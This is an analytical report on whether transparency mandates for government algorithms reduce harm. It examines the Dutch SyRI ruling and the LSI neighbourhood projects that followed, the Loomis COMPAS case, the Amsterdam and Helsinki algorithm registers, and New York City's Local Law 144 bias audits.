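# Did transparency mandates for government algorithms reduce harm?

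## What the mandates required and how disclosure could reduce harm

Governments use algorithms to choose which welfare claimants to investigate and to advise judges about defendants, and many employers use them to sort job applicants. These tools often produce a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to, for example, commit fraud or reoffend. Since 2016, courts, cities and legislatures in Europe and the United States have pushed the organisations that run these tools to disclose more about them. A transparency mandate is a law, rule or court order that requires someone to disclose information about an algorithm. Supporters usually argue that once people can see how a tool treats them, fewer will suffer from its mistakes.

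It is hard to establish whether disclosure reduced harm. Few governments counted wrongful decisions before their mandate began, so there is usually no baseline. No government applied its mandate to a random selection of courts or employers, which would have separated the effect of disclosure from that of other events, such as a newspaper investigation or the arrival of a new minister. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of 391 employers under New York City's hiring law, concluded that researchers could not know whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

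### The four main cases

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a Dutch system that linked government data to flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud. The minister of social affairs ran it at the request of bodies such as municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax office, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). It produced a "risk report" that marked a person as worth investigating.

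COMPAS is a commercial tool that US criminal courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. It uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores, each from one to ten, for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep considering the scores at sentencing. But it required a written list of cautions to accompany them, as ProPublica reported in *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016).

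An algorithm register is a public list in which a government body describes the algorithms it uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs together in 2020 and invited residents to send feedback. The cities' launch statement, *Helsinki and Amsterdam first cities in the world to launch open AI*, gives openness and public trust as the aims but names no particular harm that the registers should prevent.

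The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has done a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. A bias audit is essentially a table of how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group, or scores them highly. The table includes each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8.

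The phrase "transparency mandates for government algorithms" only loosely describes these four examples. SyRI and Loomis were lawsuits about secrecy. The Dutch claimants wanted SyRI stopped, and won when the court found its use too opaque and too hard to verify. Eric Loomis wanted a new sentence, arguing that he couldn't check the accuracy of COMPAS because it was proprietary. The registers began as voluntary projects. Local Law 144 is the only one of the four that a legislature passed to force disclosure, and it mostly binds private employers.

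Much Dutch policy on algorithms is also a response to the childcare benefits scandal. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay all the childcare benefit they had ever received, sometimes over tiny mistakes. Dual nationality counted as a risk factor, according to *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (DutchNews.nl, 2024), which covered a parliamentary inquiry. An earlier committee had blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges, according to *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (DutchNews.nl, 2020).

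NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) probably oversimplifies the affair by attributing it to an algorithm that the tax office used to find cheats (a separate system from SyRI). The algorithm could pick parents out, but people enforced the repayment demands, and publishing the algorithm would have left those demands in place. The broadcaster RTL brought the scandal to light in 2018, two years before either city had a register.

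### What counts as harm

Here, harm means an injury to a person that an algorithm's output helped cause: a wrongful investigation, lost benefits, longer detention, or an unfair job rejection. Identifying it requires a comparison with what would have happened without that output, which is hard to establish. The judge who sentenced Loomis cited the high COMPAS scores when he ruled out probation, but said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without them. If he was right, the scores did not lengthen Loomis's time in prison, but there is no way to confirm this.

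One of the signals SyRI could use was low water consumption, which might mean that a claimant lived at another address with a partner. The journalist Koen Vervloesem (2020), in *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*, pointed out that it might also mean the claimant was frugal or had a broken water meter. Officials had to investigate a flagged person before imposing any penalty, so someone with a broken meter might be investigated but not penalized. An investigation is still a harm, though a much smaller one than losing an income.

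The definition is deliberately narrow. Some people will find it too narrow because they consider the linking of their tax, housing and work records an injury in itself. The Hague court's ruling against SyRI supports their view, since it was based on the right to respect for private life and did not depend on anyone having lost a benefit.

Harm is hard to count even in a well-known case. By January 2024, 68,376 people had come forward as victims of the childcare scandal and the government had recognised 33,335 of them, DutchNews.nl (2024) reported. In June 2026, NL Times' *20000 parents wrongly compensated victims benefits scandal sources say* (2026) put the number of parents compensated in error at about 20,000. The ministry said officials had assumed early on that the records of letters to parents were incomplete, so the government had chosen to believe parents who said they had received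 no letter. That may well have been the decent choice, but it makes the number of recognised victims a poor measure of how many parents were wronged.

Officials and researchers often measure something easier than harm, most commonly compliance. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". That finding concerns how a city agency handled complaints and checked employers. Even perfect compliance would not show that the law had reduced harm. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law requires no specific action whatever a bias audit shows, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. An employer could therefore publish a very poor impact ratio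 every year, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144.

Public trust is another substitute for measuring harm, but it can fall even when harm falls. For example, a benefits office that admits its fraud model is often wrong may lose public trust in the same year that it stops harassing innocent claimants.

A longer list of algorithms might mean that a government is keeping better records or that it is using more algorithms. In September 2026 a state audit faulted New York City's oversight of its own AI tools, including its reliance on agencies to report what they use. A spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report under a different law, Local Law 35, "featured a record number of algorithmic tools documented" (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026).

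### Who receives the information

"Transparency" covers several quite different acts, and the most useful way to sort them is by who gets the information.

| Kind of disclosure | Recipient | Example | What the recipient could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The affected person | Local Law 144's notice to candidates, ten business days before the tool's use | Apply elsewhere, complain |
| Public register | Anyone who looks | The Amsterdam and Helsinki registers | Ask questions, campaign, write a news story |
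| Published audit | Anyone who looks, with figures to compare | The summary of a bias audit | Avoid an employer, start a discrimination claim |
| Warning | The official who decides | Wisconsin's written warning | Give the score less weight |
| Access to the model or data | A court or outside examiner | A technical audit of SyRI, which a Dutch party considered proposing in 2018 | Test the system for errors, order a halt |

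The affected person has the strongest reason to care but usually the least power. A New York employer may satisfy the notice rule with a general statement on its careers page that mentions no particular job. *Null Compliance* points out that the employer need not offer another way to apply unless another law requires it. SyRI gave people even less. The government kept a register of risk reports that people could ask to consult, but it did not tell them individually that they were in it, and according to Vervloesem they could not find out why the system had flagged them.

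A sentencing judge has plenty of power but little information about the tool. David Thompson, the expert witness for Loomis, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing the defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. A judge who reads a list of cautions may be more careful, but still cannot work out from it whether a particular score is wrong.

An outside examiner with the model and the data can work that out, at least in principle. The Dutch government would not allow this for SyRI. The ministry decided in 2017 to keep the risk models secret, and the state secretary, Tamara van Ark, later warned that offenders could adapt their behaviour if they knew which factors the models used. This is a serious argument for some kinds of fraud detection. Vervloesem replied that many of the factors were already public or easy to guess, and that it is hard to imagine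 a benefit cheat leaving the tap running to push up the water bill. The risk of gaming is also a much weaker objection to confidential inspection by a court than to publication.

### From disclosure to less harm

For disclosure to reduce harm, someone must publish the information, a reader must find and understand it, and someone with the power to change things must act on it. Then the system, or the decision about one person, must change.

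Modest losses at each step compound. If a hypothetical city's fraud model wrongly flags 1,000 people a year and each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, the agency issues a proper notice to 800 of them, 640 find it among their letters, 512 understand it, about 410 get an official to act, and about 328 see the investigation dropped. The process fails the other two thirds even though each step usually works. If only 5% find the notice, because it is on a web page few people visit, and the other steps still succeed 80% of the time, the process helps only about 20 people.

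This arithmetic fits notices, where each person has to protect themselves, better than registers and audits, where one determined reader can change a system for everybody. Suppose ten campaign groups each have an independent 2% chance of getting the invented city to fix its model, which would spare all 1,000 people. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, so on average about 180 people a year would be spared, nine times as many as with the notice that hardly anyone found. A small coalition of interest groups, a trade union federation and two private citizens brought about the end of SyRI in roughly this way.

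Disclosure can also fail after the information has reached the right people. Loomis's presentence report, which had the COMPAS bar charts attached, contained a warning against using the scores to decide whether to incarcerate someone or for how long. The prosecutor and the judge still cited the scores as a factor in the sentence.

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen disclosure policies covering matters from company accounts to toxic pollution, gives the fullest account of the whole sequence. It describes an "action cycle" in which an organisation discloses information, users change what they do because of it, and the organisation notices and changes its own behaviour in response. A policy has *effects* if it changes what anyone does, but it is *effective* only if the organisation's response significantly advances the policy's aim. For example, if shoppers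 ignore the nutrition label on a packet of cookies, the label has no effect. If they switch to cookies with less sugar and more saturated fat, it has an effect but doesn't benefit their hearts. The label is effective only if they end up with a healthier diet.

*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) found that some New York employers responded to Local Law 144 by giving up automated hiring tools altogether, even without enforcement. This effect did not depend on job seekers reading anything. Whether it helped applicants depends on what replaced the tools. If prejudiced recruiters took over, rejections may have become less fair, and applicants have no figures to compare because no law requires employers to disclose the bias of human reviewers.

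Fung and colleagues also explain why so much published information goes unused. People use new facts when the facts help them get something they want, arrive at the time and place of a decision, and are easy to understand. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets these conditions, while the same inspection result in an online database mostly does not. But the grade is of little value in a town with only one restaurant. Government algorithms present the same problem, because a welfare claimant cannot take the claim to a rival tax office and a defendant cannot choose a court with a better risk score. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that the action cycle can run through organised politics as well as markets. For people with no alternative, it more or less has to run through politics or the courts.

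Fung, Graham and Weil's evidence mostly concerns companies that had to publish specific facts. They distinguish these requirements from older right-to-know laws, which were meant to hold officials to account. The Transparency Policy Project, which they direct, concluded from the eighteen policies that this kind of disclosure fails more often than it succeeds, even though customers and investors can go elsewhere. Researchers have since adapted the cycle to public services such as health and education. The Journalist's Resource summarises their four-step version, in which an initiative must also trigger every step to succeed.

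## Court and government records: the Dutch SyRI ruling and what followed

The political and legal dispute over SyRI left a detailed judgment, six years of ministers' letters to parliament, an outside review and a few internal notes. From these records we can work out fairly exactly what officials stopped doing and what they continued. We can learn much less about what happened to the people affected, because nobody who wrote them counted wrongful investigations before or after the ruling.

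### How a SyRI project ran

According to The Hague District Court, Dutch officials were linking records to look for fraud years before a law authorised SyRI. In 2003 municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax office and other bodies set up the National Steering Group for Intervention Teams (LSI) to coordinate joint fraud checks. In 2005, in a project called Waterproof, officials used water companies' consumption figures to check the living arrangements of people on welfare in 65 municipalities. The data protection authority criticised how they linked the records, and government investigators responded by building a separate environment for the work, which became known as the black box. SyRI got its own statutory basis in January 2014.

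Under the statute, two or more public bodies had to apply jointly to the minister for a project. The application had to state the project's aim, the data each body would supply, and the risk model and indicators they wanted to use. LSI advised the minister, who announced the start date in the Government Gazette. The bodies then sent their files to the Benefits Intelligence Agency, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. Its staff combined the files, replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes, and ran the coded data through the risk model.

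The model was a points system in which rarer indicators were worth more points. A case whose total reached a fixed cut-off became a "potential hit". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cut-off is ten, an odd water bill is worth three points and having several lock-up garages is worth eight. Someone with both would be a potential hit, but someone with only one would not. The government itself gave lock-up garages as an example, for a person who had also registered several vehicles in a short time. But rare behaviour isn't necessarily dishonest, and some people rent several garages because they collect old cars. The points are therefore meaningful only if somebody has checked them against real cases of fraud. The State told the court that its inspectors had validated the model, but gave the court no way to see how.

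The agency decoded the hits and passed them to analysts at the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate, who decided which were worth investigating. The minister then issued risk reports on the people they selected to the participating bodies, and to the police or prosecutors if they asked. If a hit did not lead to a report, officials had to destroy the data within four weeks of finishing the analysis.

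A project could draw on 17 categories of data: work, sanctions, tax, property, grounds for exclusion from benefits, trade, housing, identity, civic integration, compliance history, student finance, pensions, obligations to look for work, debts, benefits and subsidies, permits, and whether a person had health insurance. No project had to use them all, but the court found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that the list left out.

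SyRI was used on a small scale. Between 2008 and 2014 LSI oversaw 160 projects, and only 22 of them used SyRI or its forerunners. From 2015 officials launched five more SyRI projects: two in Rotterdam, one in Capelle aan den IJssel, one in Haarlem and one called G.A.L.O.P. II. The State confirmed at the hearing that it had applied SyRI only in "problem districts".

It is hard to establish how much fraud the SyRI projects uncovered, because neither the judgment nor the government's letter accepting it gives a total. The claimants argued that the projects had produced no results. The State cited estimates of the size of the problem, such as €153 million in social security fraud, but these don't show how much SyRI caught. The participating bodies had to report the outcome of their risk reports to the minister within 20 months of a project's start, so the ministry should have had figures.

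In that letter, the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), state secretary Van Ark conceded that SyRI had not proved to be an efficient and effective way of fighting fraud. This was part of her reason for not appealing.

### Why the State lost

The claimants described SyRI as a dragnet that used deep learning. The State replied that it merely compared existing records using a simple decision tree. The judges couldn't tell who was right because the State had not disclosed the model or its indicators and had offered no other evidence they could verify. They provisionally assumed that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the law allowed it.

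The State lost the case because of this secrecy. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a government to interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society, which requires a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion. The Hague District Court sided with the State on much of this test, agreeing that benefit fraud was a serious problem, that the government should use new technology against it, and that there was a pressing social need for legislation of this kind.

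The State lost because the court found the safeguards inadequate. The judges could not see the model, so they could not check whether its indicators were valid or whether it had come to associate fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. The State pointed out that human analysts looked for mistakes before anyone issued a risk report. The court considered this insufficient because the analysts' method was also secret.

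The court also counted the law's weak notice rules against the State. Officials did not have to tell people that SyRI had processed their data, and a risk report could stay in the register for two years without its subject knowing. In one of the Rotterdam projects, in Bloemhof and Hillesluis, officials used a model letter to inform residents, but the law did not require it.

The lack of notice also affected who could sue. Two of the claimants were private citizens, both writers, and the court declared their claims inadmissible because they had not shown any concrete link between SyRI and their own lives. Most people probably could not have shown one, because the government did not have to tell them that SyRI had used their data. The case could proceed because Dutch law lets interest groups sue on behalf of the people they represent without identifying a specific victim.

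Some of the court's objections had little to do with public disclosure. Each body in a project judged for itself whether its own data were necessary, and no independent party reviewed the whole combination in advance. LSI's advice did not bind the minister, and it came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The judges weighed these weaknesses together and wrote that the law needed either insight into the model or further safeguards to make up for the lack of it. So a secret model might have survived if an independent inspector had been able to examine it. The ruling did not establish a right to see the government's algorithms, though some people cite it as if it did.

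### What the ruling left in place

The court declared that Section 65 of the SUWI Act, the statute that organises the Dutch work and benefits agencies, had no binding effect, and neither did the detailed SyRI rules made under it. Formally, the ruling applied only to the four organisations with admissible claims and the people whose interests they represent. In practice, it ended SyRI because Van Ark promised to refuse any new request.

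But the court left Section 64 in force, which lets the same public bodies exchange data to fight the same kinds of fraud without using SyRI. The judges also refused to order the State to destroy the data it had collected. They refused the claimants' request to order publication of the models used in Capelle and G.A.L.O.P. II as well. They said that a separate administrative procedure existed for that, and that the unlawfulness of the legislation did not in itself oblige the State to hand over the model.

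The ruling, a famous victory for transparency, therefore left the model secret. The public learned a little from the lawsuit because the State had to explain the points and the cut-off in its defence. But nobody outside government got the means to test whether SyRI had flagged the wrong people, and the judgment did not lead to letters telling people they had been flagged.

The immediate effect on residents was probably small. When Van Ark wrote to parliament on 23 April 2020, no SyRI projects were running, and nobody had requested a new one for some time. Her letter also gave reason to expect more work of the same kind, because she wanted to develop a new instrument with better privacy safeguards and said that regular enforcement, including cooperation within LSI, had to continue.

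Supporters of the case saw wider effects. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* credits the judgment with prompting the Dutch employment agency to review its fraud systems, and reports that many municipal councils began to question local systems like SyRI. These responses suggest that officials were paying attention, though a review may leave a system unchanged. It also reports that the tax office shut down a fraud detection system, but this followed investigations by the data protection authority, so it is weak evidence of the ruling's effect.

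### Reporters find the neighbourhood projects

Most LSI projects had never needed SyRI. In the most common type, the "neighbourhood-oriented approach", a municipality picked an area and several agencies worked together to look for suspicious addresses there. These projects continued after February 2020 and attracted little public attention until journalists began asking for documents.

The investigation described in Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* began when the newsroom sent Utrecht a freedom-of-information request asking whether the city used algorithms to predict welfare fraud. Utrecht replied that it did not do so citywide, but did in Overvecht, a low-income neighbourhood. The reporters then worked with Argos, an investigative programme of the Dutch broadcaster VPRO, and found that agencies had singled out dozens of poor neighbourhoods in the same way. They published their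 findings in 2022.

The documents contained lists of risk indicators. Residents could be flagged for having a baby as a single mother on welfare or for having a partner who lived abroad. Officials also looked at age, gender, water and electricity use, vehicles, bank accounts and debts. Some project plans mentioned a risk model that the national benefits authority used to pick out addresses. The reporters confirmed that this model was the one involved in the childcare benefits scandal.

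In Zaandam, near Amsterdam, the investigation targeted a single apartment building. A mother of three recalled inspectors barging in and telling her to cooperate or risk losing her benefits. By her account, they went through the family's laundry and asked whether her husband was having an affair. This is one anonymous person's memory, but it describes a kind of harm that does not appear in ministers' letters. It also shows how intrusive an investigation can be, even when no penalty follows.

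Later reporting produced more cases. For *Digital profiling of Dutch low income, minority neighbourhoods spirals* (2024), Lighthouse Reports and its regional partners sent requests to 21 municipalities about various kinds of profiling, some unconnected with LSI. In Gelderland they followed a young woman with multiple sclerosis, whom they called Fatima. Officials had profiled residents by family relations, water use and age, among other things, and then accused her of secretly living with her parents. They blocked her welfare, although she was entitled to it whichever house she lived in. In internal emails, an investigator mentioned surnames that made them wonder. Fatima was clearly harmed, because she lost income, but it isn't certain how much of the harm came from the profiling and how much from officials who misapplied the rules and may have been prejudiced.

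### Was LSI just SyRI again?

After consulting legal experts and the original claimants, Lighthouse's reporters concluded that the government had "silently continued to deploy a slightly adapted SyRI". Tijmen Wisman, who chaired one of the claimant organisations, said the practices he had objected to continued after the ruling.

Ministers Karien van Gennip and Carola Schouten, answering parliament's questions in the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2023), dated 26 January, said that LSI worked differently from SyRI. SyRI had pooled everybody's data to generate suspicions, they said, whereas in an LSI project each agency brought its own. It uploaded the addresses to its own folder in a secure system, where the other agencies could not see them. A municipal project leader listed the addresses that interested at least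 two agencies, and officials then met to discuss them and agree who would do what. The ministers stressed that people did this work and that the process was not automated.

This is a real difference, because under SyRI a resident whom no agency suspected could still become a hit because of how several files fitted together. LSI's procedure made that much less likely. Lighthouse's wording is also unfair on the history. LSI had run well over a hundred projects without SyRI before 2015, so the neighbourhood approach can't really be an adaptation of SyRI. Van Ark had also announced in 2020 that LSI's work would go on, so the continuation was not entirely silent, though she did not spell out what it meant for people in places like Overvecht.

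The ministers' answer is weaker on where the suspicions came from. In their letter, they disclosed that until mid-July 2020, five months after the ruling, the benefits authority had used the score from its risk classification model as one factor in choosing addresses for LSI. An algorithm had therefore helped choose the addresses that people discussed. Unusual water use was also still one of the signals.

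The ministers also wrote that inspectors visited a home only with the resident's consent. The mother in Zaandam had consented, but only because she believed her benefits depended on it.

An outside review gives a better test because it examined the working methods that had worried the court. The ministry commissioned *Privacy en non-discriminatie bij samenwerking in de Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (2024) from Pro Facto, a research bureau, which studied four LSI projects in detail and interviewed the agencies and outside experts. Pro Facto found that officials paid a lot of attention to privacy, but that LSI had no procedural safeguards aimed specifically at discrimination. Nobody formally tested for unequal treatment when choosing a project, validating the indicators or selecting people, and nobody monitored whether some groups turned up too often among the flagged addresses.

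The review also found that agencies could not see how their partners had selected the data they shared, although privacy law made them jointly responsible for it. The national agencies had their own checks, such as statistical tests for biased indicators, but municipalities, which often took part only once or a few times, had no standard procedure for LSI work.

| | SyRI | LSI neighbourhood projects |
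|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 65, which the court struck down | Section 64, which the court left alone |
| What each agency supplied | Files on many residents | Addresses it already considered suspicious |
| How officials chose cases | A secret points model, then analysts | Each agency's own criteria, then a joint discussion |
| Who could check the selection | Not the court or the people flagged | Not even the partner agencies, as Pro Facto found |
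| Protection against discrimination | The court could not assess it | No specific procedural safeguards |

The ministers were right to distinguish LSI from SyRI on the law and the technology. But LSI had many of the same faults as SyRI on the question that mattered most to residents, which was whether anybody could check that officials had picked them for a good reason. Pro Facto studied procedures and did not count outcomes, so its findings show that LSI could have discriminated without noticing, not that it did.

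### From a pause to an end

The neighbourhood projects ended gradually. The tax office and the benefits authority had stopped joining new LSI projects in July 2021, before the reporting. The finance ministry's data protection officer wanted a privacy assessment of the whole partnership, and LSI had only assessed individual projects.

In the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de Ministers van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2023), dated 20 November, Van Gennip and Schouten announced that the partners would start no new neighbourhood projects until they had finished that broader assessment. Projects already under way would continue, as would LSI's other projects, which targeted a theme such as a particular industry. The announcement therefore gave no immediate protection to people living in areas with running projects. Lighthouse Reports later wrote that the government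 had announced a halt to all neighbourhood projects, which overstates the decision. Follow The Money, one of Lighthouse's partners, came closer when it described the method as temporarily halted.

A year later, the new minister, Y.J. van Hijum, reported in a letter of 4 November (*Onderzoeken uitgevoerd ten behoeve van de Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams*, 2024) that the last neighbourhood projects had finished and that none would start while LSI was still acting on the review's recommendations. Van Hijum also passed on Pro Facto's conclusion that LSI had done too little to prevent discrimination. This was the first time in the sequence that a minister told parliament that outside reviewers had found the safeguards against discrimination insufficient.

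On 19 May 2025, Van Hijum told parliament that the partnership was permanently dropping the neighbourhood approach because it no longer had enough support among the agencies (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2025). They had also reconsidered whether the fight against abuse needed to take place in neighbourhoods. The partnership changed its name from LSI to LSN, which stands for a national partnership on compliance with social security and labour law.

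The partnership continues and still relies on Section 64, but it now intends to focus on themes. The minister gave labour migrants as an example. Van Hijum promised that no project based on data sharing would start until all the safeguards were in place. The new approach could be a substantial improvement, or it could move the same problem from poor neighbourhoods to migrant workers. Pro Facto's warning about indirect discrimination seems more relevant to a project about migrants than to one about a postcode.

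The government's enforcement policy for 2026 to 2029 points towards more data sharing. In the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de Ministers van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2026), dated 1 April, ministers said that cooperation and data sharing between agencies, within the limits of the law, were especially important in large abuse cases. They listed the tension between privacy and data exchange as a dilemma and did not claim to have solved it. The ministry's (SZW) draft planning scheduled a further letter on joint action within LSN for the third quarter of 2026.

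### The Data Processing by Partnerships Act

The Data Processing by Partnerships Act, which took effect on 1 March 2025, sets out when four existing partnerships, listed by the Government of the Netherlands (2024), may process data jointly. The Act is newer than SyRI but does not replace it. The Care and Safety Houses deal with complicated personal cases, such as domestic violence and youth crime. The Regional Information and Expertise Centres work against organised crime. The Financial Expertise Centre tries to keep criminal money out of the financial sector, and iCOV writes reports that help officials trace hidden assets that may be criminal or untaxed.

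LSN is not on the list, so the Act gives it no new powers to look for benefit fraud. Section 64 covers any alliance between the agencies it designates, while the new Act names particular partnerships and sets conditions and safeguards for each one's work. That addresses part of the Hague court's complaint about vague limits. But the partnerships handle some very sensitive information, and iCOV's reports on hidden wealth are at least somewhat similar to SyRI's risk reports.

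The SyRI claimants argued in Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), an early letter to the cabinet about the bill, that by not appealing the SyRI ruling the government had accepted the court's reasoning about limits and safeguards. Parliament still passed the bill.

According to an internal note from February 2025, some of LSN's partners would like permanent regional teams modelled on the Regional Information and Expertise Centres. If they get them, LSN will start to resemble the partnerships in the new Act, while still operating under the older and looser Section 64.

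### Did the ruling or the reporting do more?

A case history can put events in order and rule some explanations out, but it can't show what would have happened otherwise.

The order of events suggests that the reporting, more than the ruling, ended neighbourhood profiling. LSI's projects mostly continued unchanged after the ruling in 2020, and ministers publicly defended them. After the reporting in 2022, Schouten promised an external review, and Parliament demanded answers that December. New projects stopped in November 2023, and the approach had ended by May 2025.

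There is also some direct evidence from inside the ministry. In the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Nota Kamerbrief vernieuwde koers en nieuwe naam LSN* (2025), officials advising Van Hijum on his letter to parliament reminded him that it was the neighbourhood approach that had led to media attention and parliamentary questions. An attached note from February adds that neighbourhood projects had once made up the majority of LSI's work, so the partners were giving up something substantial. Officials cited the reviewers' recommendations and society's changing view of enforcement as reasons for the decision, and neither note gives the press as the reason. But one of those reviews existed because ministers had promised it to a parliament that was already asking questions.

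Some facts do not fit this account well. The benefits authority stopped using its risk score for LSI in July 2020, well before the exposure, and the ministers did not explain why. The ruling may have alarmed its managers, but the childcare scandal may have done so too. The two agencies that withdrew in 2021 did so on the advice of a data protection officer, who demanded an overall assessment. That demand resembled the court's complaint that nobody reviewed SyRI projects as a whole. One of the reviews was due anyway, because the partners' agreement required an evaluation every five years.

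The childcare scandal is the biggest complication. Pro Facto named it as one of the main reasons for the closer scrutiny of enforcement that led parliament to ask about LSI. Its effects also reached beyond data projects. In their 2026 policy letter, ministers complained that officials in a considerable number of municipalities were imposing no fines or other measures for fear of making mistakes. Given such caution, the government might have abandoned neighbourhood profiling even without Lighthouse, although probably later.

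The reporting probably did more than the ruling to end the neighbourhood projects. The ruling ended a little-used instrument and made it hard to bring back. It also gave reporters a standard to measure LSI against, and without it "the government checks for fraud in poor areas" might have been a much smaller story. The key disclosure came through an ordinary freedom-of-information law not written with algorithms in mind, and journalists and members of parliament used it. Residents appear in the record mostly as people reporters sought out.

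It is unknown whether fewer of those residents now face wrongful investigations. Under LSI's procedure, an address that interested only one agency went back to that agency, which could investigate it alone. The end of the joint projects may therefore have spared some households an investigation, while for others it may only have changed which official visits. To find out, each agency would have to publish how many home visits it made and how many of its decisions were overturned in each neighbourhood, going back to before 2020.

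## Court records: Loomis and the American cases that forced disclosure

American judges have faced the same kind of secrecy that troubled the Hague court in the SyRI case, and they have responded in very different ways. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let sentencing judges keep using COMPAS but attached a warning to the scores. People sued over formulas that set disability budgets in Idaho, hours of home care in Arkansas and teachers' ratings in Texas, and officials in each state had to give up the formula, or at least its most damaging use. Results for people afterwards were mixed despite these victories, especially in Arkansas.

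### The case against Loomis

In early 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. They said he had driven the car. Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting, and he pleaded guilty to the two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dismissed the other three but "read them in", so the judge could still count them against him at sentencing. The maximum was seventeen and a half years. Judge Scott Horne gave him six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

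COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales, but Horne had other reasons to impose a severe sentence. He found the prosecution's account of the shooting more believable, and the COMPAS report listed twelve earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Loomis's lawyer conceded before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. The case was therefore poor evidence that a secret score had lengthened anyone's time in prison, though it was still a reasonable way to ask whether judges should see such scores at all.

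### Three arguments about due process

Loomis argued that the scores had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways.

Loomis first argued that he could not check the accuracy of his COMPAS risk scores. Wisconsin defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, which includes a right to review the presentence report. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret and would not reveal how it weighed each factor. Loomis compared his position to that of the prisoner in *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on information that the defence never saw.

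The court thought the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, and he could have corrected any wrong answers. But that would not have shown him how the formula used them. If the report had listed twelve arrests when the true number was ten, Loomis could have proved the mistake, but he could not have found out whether two fewer arrests would change a high score to a medium one. Nor could he show that the formula gave arrests too much weight. The court acknowledged that the evidence on accuracy was mixed. A New York study had found COMPAS satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prisons had found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, and a 2010 study had found that the general scale met the usual standard but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not completed its own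 study.

Loomis's second argument was that a sentence should fit the individual, whereas COMPAS describes groups. His expert witness compared COMPAS to car insurance, where a company can identify risky groups of drivers without knowing which drivers will crash. The corrections department warned in its own guidance that someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision, would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence. The court accepted all this but held that a sentence was still individual enough if the score was only one factor and the judge was free to disagree with it.

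The third argument concerned gender, and the secrecy hampered the court itself in assessing it. Loomis believed COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The State said everyone took the same assessment, and men were then compared with men and women with women. Neither side could prove its account. The difference matters because a man would score higher than a woman with identical answers under the first design, but may well score lower under the second, since he is compared with other men, who tend to be riskier than women.

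The court decided it did not need to know which account was right. It held that using gender made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender when sentencing him. He had also not brought an equal protection claim, the usual way to challenge sex discrimination. Still, the court's conclusion about accuracy is odd, because it did not know how the tool used gender.

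### The written warning

The court rejected all three arguments but attached conditions to COMPAS. Any presentence report that includes the scores must now carry a written warning with five cautions for the judge:

- Northpointe's claim to secrecy has prevented disclosure of how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can pick out high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
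- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Officials must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help the Department of Corrections with treatment, supervision and parole, and did not develop it for sentencing.

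The warning must also list the limits on a score's use. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The judge may consider it when deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the deciding factor. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

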